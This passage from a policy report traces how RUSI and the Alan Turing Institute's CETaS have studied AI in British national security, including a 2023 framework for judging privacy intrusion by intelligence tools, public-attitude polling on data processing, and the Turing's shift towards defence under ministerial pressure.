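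No joint study from after 2022 has turned up. Both institutions have continued to publish on privacy technology, but apparently separately. CETaS produced *The Future of Privacy by Design Technology*, about the effects of encryption and similar designs on British security. RUSI's *Privacy-enhancing technologies in the crypto industry* (Owen, 2026) drew on a discussion convened by the Home Office and the National Economic Crime Centre about reconciling users' privacy with financial rules. The likeliest explanation is that CETaS could do this kind of research with its own staff once Janjeva had moved there.

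RUSI still has a research stream on technology, surveillance and intelligence policy, and cites its past work on AI and police data ethics, but its main interest in AI has shifted. According to RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*, its researchers now study how states can gain a strategic advantage from AI at a time of geopolitical tension. Their military work includes finding targets, fitting AI into defence systems and detecting insider threats. Other projects cover online hate and the use of AI by Russian disinformation groups.

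The people are different as well. James Sullivan directs the cyber and technology team, where Pia Hüsch, Gareth Mott and Joseph Jarnecki work on AI. Justin Bronk, Noah Sylvia and Jack Watling approach it from military science, and Claudia Wallner and Antonio Giustozzi from the study of terrorism and conflict. Jarnecki worked on democratic oversight of intelligence services at King's College London before joining RUSI, according to RUSI's *Joseph Jarnecki*, but he now researches cyber security and economic security. RUSI evidently has people who could take up the old questions about surveillance, but they are mostly working on other things.

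### The Turing's turn towards security

The Turing, by contrast, has moved towards national security, which CETaS already covered, under pressure from the government. In a letter of July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that "defence and national security projects should form a core" of the institute's activities, as quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). He also asked for closer relationships with the intelligence community. Existing work outside defence "would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

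Jean Innes, chief executive since 2023, announced her resignation on 4 September. She said that the institute's reorganisation was nearly complete and that the time was right for new leadership. Staff had been protesting about job cuts and cancelled projects. *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports their allegation that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute focused on defence. The institute had received £100 million in core funding the year before.

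The institute kept some of its other work. In October 2025 it announced a programme with three areas: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). A year later, The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* included an advertisement for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling". The advertisement listed the institute's mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and fundamental AI research, but did not mention health.

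By then George Williamson was in charge. He had previously led HMGCC, the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies. His successor at HMGCC took over in May 2026. In October Williamson said that the Turing would focus mainly on national resilience, including protecting critical systems and spotting state-backed disinformation. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he told the Guardian (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). In June the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models from Anthropic, an American AI company. Williamson accepted that the Turing couldn't match such companies' budgets, and proposed building smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

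### CETaS and the Turing's independence

CETaS stands to gain from the change. It used to belong to one programme among many, and its subject is now at the centre of the institute's work. Its researchers need officials to talk to them, and Williamson knows that world as an insider. Better access could help with the main weakness of the open-source study, which could not examine what the agencies were doing. If the Turing builds models for national use, CETaS could study their risks alongside the people who make them.

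Critics are more worried about the institute as a whole. The Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones said that a focus on defence was not "inherently problematic", but that making it almost the Turing's only work would pervert the original mission. He wanted the institute to give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethics and regulation of AI. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) also reports an allegation that senior managers told staff that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. If true, this should concern CETaS, which mostly produces policy research. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned that the narrower focus could exclude many academics from the Turing's work.

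The government replied that the Turing is independent but relies heavily on public money, so it is fair for ministers to have "some kind of input" on its future. That is a reasonable position on which subjects to fund, and none of these critics gives an example of a minister changing a finding. But a funder can also influence research by refusing to fund studies it doesn't want. CETaS has always faced this risk because it works closely with the agencies, but the risk is greater now that the rest of the institute depends on the same ministers' approval of its security work.

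RUSI also has close ties to the state, and its distinguished fellows include former heads of MI5 and GCHQ. But its mixed income gives it more freedom than the Turing to study subjects the government would prefer to leave alone. RUSI's own AI research has turned mainly to strategy and defence, so most of the work on machine intrusion now falls to CETaS, which is part of the Turing and so more exposed to ministers' wishes.

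## CETaS's later work on privacy, public opinion and AI policy

In 2020 RUSI's researchers advised the intelligence agencies to reassess proportionality whenever they apply AI to data they already hold, but gave little detail on how to do it. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) tried to supply a method in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*. Janjeva and Oswald had both worked on the 2020 study, and Oswald was now a senior research associate at the Turing.

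Muffy Calder, who worked with CETaS on the new framework, is a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow and a former Chief Scientific Adviser for Scotland. She was already advising IPCO, which oversees the agencies, as chair of its Technology Advisory Panel (TAP). The panel had been exploring ways to measure privacy intrusion since 2018, and the framework drew on its work.

### Fourteen interviews and a facial recognition case

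The researchers reviewed the law and held interviews and focus groups with 14 people between September 2022 and January 2023. The participants came from government agencies and law enforcement, or were lawyers outside government with relevant experience. They also judged whether an intrusion was necessary and proportionate in three fictional scenarios. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and included few academics. They quote only lawyers and law enforcement staff, who could say whether a set of questions would be usable in their work but were less likely to challenge that work.

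Even this group disagreed about whether a machine is less intrusive than a person. One government lawyer thought it important that a machine could make the first selection without anything "being apparent to human consciousness". A law enforcement lawyer was less sure, arguing that an agency shouldn't let a computer do anything it wouldn't let a person do, and that even when a person would be allowed to do it, the computer was only "perhaps" less intrusive.

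The Court of Appeal had considered a similar question in 2020, in a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a member of the public, complained that this violated his privacy, and argued that the judges should also count the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges refused, holding that the effect on Bridges was negligible and that adding other people did not make it weightier: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Bridges won his appeal on other grounds.

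If courts take the same view of intelligence data, a software search of ten million people's records would count as little more intrusive than a search of one person's. Janjeva and colleagues contrast this with the legal scholar Bernard Keenan's argument that such systems place whole populations under surveillance, and that many negligible intrusions can add up to a disproportionate one. The Investigatory Powers Act is closer to Keenan's position. It treats bulk personal datasets as a special concern because most people in them are of no interest to the agencies.

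The judges in *Bridges* had reason to concentrate on one man because they were ruling on his complaint about two occasions. An agency deciding whether to use a tool has no such reason, since it is choosing for everyone in the dataset. It can take them all into account, whatever a court would later say about any one of them.

### The framework applied to a message-sorting tool

The framework consists of questions under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. It covers the whole life of a tool, from collecting the data to using the output.

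Suppose a counterterrorism unit has lawfully intercepted two million messages. So far, its analysts have searched them for suspects' names and phone numbers. The unit now wants to use a language model to score every message for signs that someone is planning an attack, and to show analysts the highest-scoring messages.

The unit has to consider both the messages it will analyse and the data for training and testing the model. For each, it asks how sensitive the data are, how many people of no interest they include, and whether it could use less. Some of the messages will contain medical details or legally privileged advice. The unit should also ask whether anonymised or artificial messages would do for training and testing, and check that the training data resemble the messages it will analyse. A model trained on English messages from old cases and then run on several languages may make more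 errors about speakers of the other languages.

**Results.** The longest list covers how accurate the results are, whether anyone can explain them, who receives them, and whether staff will act on them alone. The unit must say whether the tool serves one investigation or a general purpose, whether it greatly increases the number of results, and how the intrusion grows as the tool covers more people. It must also consider the effect on communities with protected characteristics, have a way to report errors, and check whether results could lead to further collection or pass automatically to another system. For example, if a high score triggered a request for the sender's location data, one mistake would cause a second intrusion before anybody had read the message.

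**Human inspection.** The unit asks when people will look at the results, whether they will understand them, and whether they can keep up. Suppose it has ten analysts who can each read 200 messages a day. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the messages, the analysts will have 20,000 innocent messages to read, which is ten days' work. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% would cut this to a day, but the model would miss more real plots. Knack, Carter and Babuta's 2022 report found that analysts generally regard a missed threat as the most serious error. The unit will therefore be tempted to choose the looser threshold and read more innocent people's messages.

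The questions about tool design cover biases and assumptions in the algorithm, how much data it needs, how soon it will need retraining and how much control users have over thresholds. The unit must also say whether the tool is a prototype and whether it automates an existing process or creates a new capability. In this example the capability is new, because ten analysts could never have read two million messages. The unit therefore can't claim that the model reduces intrusion.

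The unit needs data management rules on access, protection against loss, and deletion. It may have to keep the messages used for training longer than ordinary operational data, so it can retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

**Timelines and resources.** The unit considers how urgent and serious the threat is, and whether it has the computing power and labelled data to get results in time. If it expects an attack within days, it may be able to justify a higher error rate than it could in a long investigation.

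The questions are mainly meant to help staff decide whether a less intrusive method exists and whether the balance is fair. In this case, the unit could first run the model only on messages to or from people already connected with a suspect. If that found what the unit needed, scoring the rest would be hard to justify. The answers to the questions don't add up to a score. Many of the lawyers distrusted numerical measures of proportionality, and one law enforcement interviewee feared that they would create "false confidence".

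Janjeva and colleagues also suggest sketching graphs of how one factor changes with another, such as the model's uncertainty and the number of messages people must read. One less convincing example shows collateral intrusion (intrusion on people of no interest) falling as the data become more sensitive, on the reasoning that more sensitive data will include fewer such people. That may be true of a list of convicted terrorists, but medical records are very sensitive and cover almost everyone.

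### Gaps from 2020 and the use of the framework

The framework gives the agencies a practical way to reassess old data, which the 2020 study called for. RUSI had also warned that algorithmic profiling might be more intrusive than manual analysis, and would raise further human rights concerns if people saw it as biased. Staff have to address these concerns before they use a tool, by answering the 2023 questions about inaccurate results and protected groups.

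It makes less progress on cumulative intrusion. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that an organisation count its automated systems, track how much data they process and map how the systems feed into one another. This would reveal growth that separate assessments miss, but they don't offer a way to tell when the total has become too great. Researchers were still working on the measurement problem in February 2026, when one of the four panels at a workshop described in the Policing Project's *Bulk Data and AI* was about quantifying and visualising the intensity of state surveillance.

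The 2023 study also raises a difficulty that the 2020 one did not develop. An agency may want to collect personal data now to train a system that will reduce intrusion later, for instance by recognising irrelevant images so that the agency never stores them. An agency could defend almost any collection of training data by promising future benefits, so Janjeva and colleagues sensibly want agencies to measure whether the reductions happen.

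The framework leaves the first judgement with the organisation that wants the tool, as the 2020 proposals did. Janjeva and colleagues cite research on European counterterrorism law by Fiona de Londras and Jasmin Tregidga, who found a risk that assessments made in advance will reinforce the assumptions behind a policy. Janjeva and colleagues hope their questions will challenge such assumptions, but a team that is keen on a tool can also answer the questions in the tool's favour. Completing the questions also does not protect an agency that breaks the law. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled in a case involving MI5 that describing a failure as a risk did not excuse it.

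The clearest sign of adoption is the TAP's voluntary assessment aid of 2025, which builds on the framework and brought its questions into IPCO's own advice. The aid is weaker evidence of independent approval, because Calder chaired the panel when she co-wrote the framework and the panel's earlier work had helped to shape it. It also doesn't show that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ has used the questions on a real tool, or rejected a tool because of the answers.

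### Public attitudes to human and machine processing

Janjeva and colleagues had recommended regular surveys of what the public considers intrusive. In April 2025, CETaS published one, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025). It combined an online poll by the research company Savanta with a 33-person citizens' panel run by the public engagement company Hopkins Van Mil.

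The poll's 3,554 respondents came from two samples. According to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025), the company interviewed 3,035 adults on 31 October and in November 2024, and weighted their answers to represent the UK adult population. It interviewed another 519 people aged 18 to 24 and weighted their answers separately to give a better picture of young adults.

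Support for the agencies collecting and processing personal data depended heavily on the purpose. Most of the figures below come from Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security*, and the exact figure for terrorism and serious crime comes from Carter's *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime*.

| Purpose | Adults in support |
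|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
| Detecting foreign government spies | 75% |
| Investigating a crime with a suspected link to the person | 69% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategies and policies | About half |
| Creating automated tools to predict future behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing data with commercial organisations | Under a third |

Another 28% opposed using personal data to train predictive tools, leaving about 30% with no clear view. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports much lower support for such tools, one in ten, and attributes the figure to Oswald. That figure may count only strong support. Northumbria's figure seems safer to use because the university published it alongside the matching figure for opposition.

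For every type of data in the poll, including public social media posts, more than a fifth of adults opposed processing by the agencies and more than a quarter opposed processing by the police. Half of those aged 18 to 34 supported the agencies' processing of public posts, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Support was 52% among adults the researchers classed as vulnerable, ten points lower than among others.

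Neither the poll nor the panel found that people regarded automated processing as inherently more or less intrusive than processing by a person. This is awkward for Babuta's 2019 argument that AI protects privacy by leaving human analysts less to read, and it gives little support to critics who think automated analysis is worse. However, an average can hide strong opposing views, and many respondents may never have thought about the question. Some 61% said they understood the agencies' work only "slightly" or "not at all", and 7% said "a lot".

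Once they knew more, the panel's members supported machine learning if they had assurances about accuracy, fairness, safeguards and human oversight, conditions that a poll percentage can't capture. Oswald said many people assumed there was minimal oversight, and were surprised and reassured to learn what the agencies had to do before collecting data. But Powell, speaking about the same research, said people became more concerned when they learned what the agencies did, such as collecting facial recognition data. The effect of information therefore seems to depend on whether people hear about the agencies' powers or the controls on them. Powell and colleagues concluded that greater awareness of oversight would probably increase trust. That is plausible, but a campaign that explained the controls and included little about the powers would be a poor test of informed consent.

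RUSI's earlier paper *Security Trumps Privacy in British Attitudes to Cyber-Surveillance* reported a poll in which 21% of respondents named government surveillance among their main online concerns, while 39% named companies collecting and sharing personal data. The 2025 poll points to a similar distrust of companies. It also compared human and machine processing, and Northumbria University describes this comparison as the first in a national security setting.

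### What public approval can justify

Public opinion has some bearing on the legal test of proportionality. When an agency balances individual rights against the interests of the community, it helps to know how much weight people give to catching terrorists and what privacy they expect in different settings. But public opinion can't establish whether a tool works or whether a less intrusive method would do the same job. People who support using data to stop terrorism may also assume that the software is accurate, and may change their minds if they learn it isn't.

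A majority can't consent on behalf of everyone. The right to privacy exists partly to protect people whom most of the public would be content to put under surveillance. If young or vulnerable people are less willing to accept surveillance, an agency should find out why rather than treat older people's support as an answer to the objections.

Oswald took a firmer position on intrusion than the 2020 study had. She said that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if software does all the later analysis and nobody sees the data. Her claim is about collection, so it doesn't settle whether each later analysis by a machine adds to the intrusion. For data an agency already holds, that is the most important question.

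Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the discussion at which the researchers presented their findings. He warned that AI could let investigations cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible", with consequences for privacy, proportionality and collateral intrusion. The practitioners interviewed in 2022 and 2023 had rarely or never raised the effects of scale themselves. Leveson's office has to decide how much weight to give those effects, and it gets little guidance from a court ruling that refused to multiply small intrusions by the number of people affected.

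### AI policy beyond surveillance

CETaS has also moved into subjects with no clear precedent in RUSI's programme on the agencies' use of AI, including the security of university research. Megan Hughes, who also led CETaS's 2024 report for GCHQ, was lead author of a report on protecting British AI research from espionage and theft. According to Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security*, the report found that universities had an inconsistent understanding of the risks and that researchers had little incentive to follow government guidance. Its 13 recommendations included compulsory security training and standard risk assessments before researchers publish work on AI.

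A risk assessment could limit academic freedom, which Hughes said the government and universities would have to balance against security. It could delay or discourage publication, which lets other researchers find mistakes, including dangerous ones. The case for an assessment is stronger for work with a specific military use than for AI research in general, where much of the knowledge is already public.

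In April 2026 a CETaS report examined 15 approaches that might shape the next generation of AI, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, the researchers assessed how each might overcome current limits in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality. They concluded that major advances were unlikely to come from larger models alone, and would more likely come from combining several approaches.

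They wanted the government to set up a permanent group to assess AI developments for national security. They also recommended secure places to test advanced systems, shared access to experimental hardware, a broader range of technical skills and faster adoption. Janjeva, who spoke for CETaS on the report, argued that Britain would lose its ability to shape events if it waited for the effects to appear. The 2020 study had relied on a consensus that general AI was decades away. A group that keeps revising its assessment guards against that kind of error better than another forecast would.

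Spotting a new approach early would help the British government prepare for new threats, but it might not bring much technological advantage. The researchers expected access to large amounts of computing power to remain a key difference between countries. They also expected AI to automate more AI research, allowing developers to pursue many more ideas at once. Both trends favour the companies with the most computing power, which can try all 15 approaches and quickly copy any that work elsewhere.

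The same problem affects the smaller, nationally owned models that Williamson wants the Turing to build. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* questions attempts to build everything at home, because the most advanced systems need so much capital, talent and energy that only a few developers are likely to produce them. Williamson's plan partly avoids this objection, but a small model could replace a foreign one only for tasks it can do well enough. The agencies may most need the strongest systems for work such as cyber defence.

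*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at Cambridge, raises a different concern, that Britain's spending on infrastructure and research could lead to "managed dependence" unless the government connects it with industrial strategy and procurement. On that view, the Turing could build a good national model and Britain would still be just as dependent if public bodies kept buying foreign ones.
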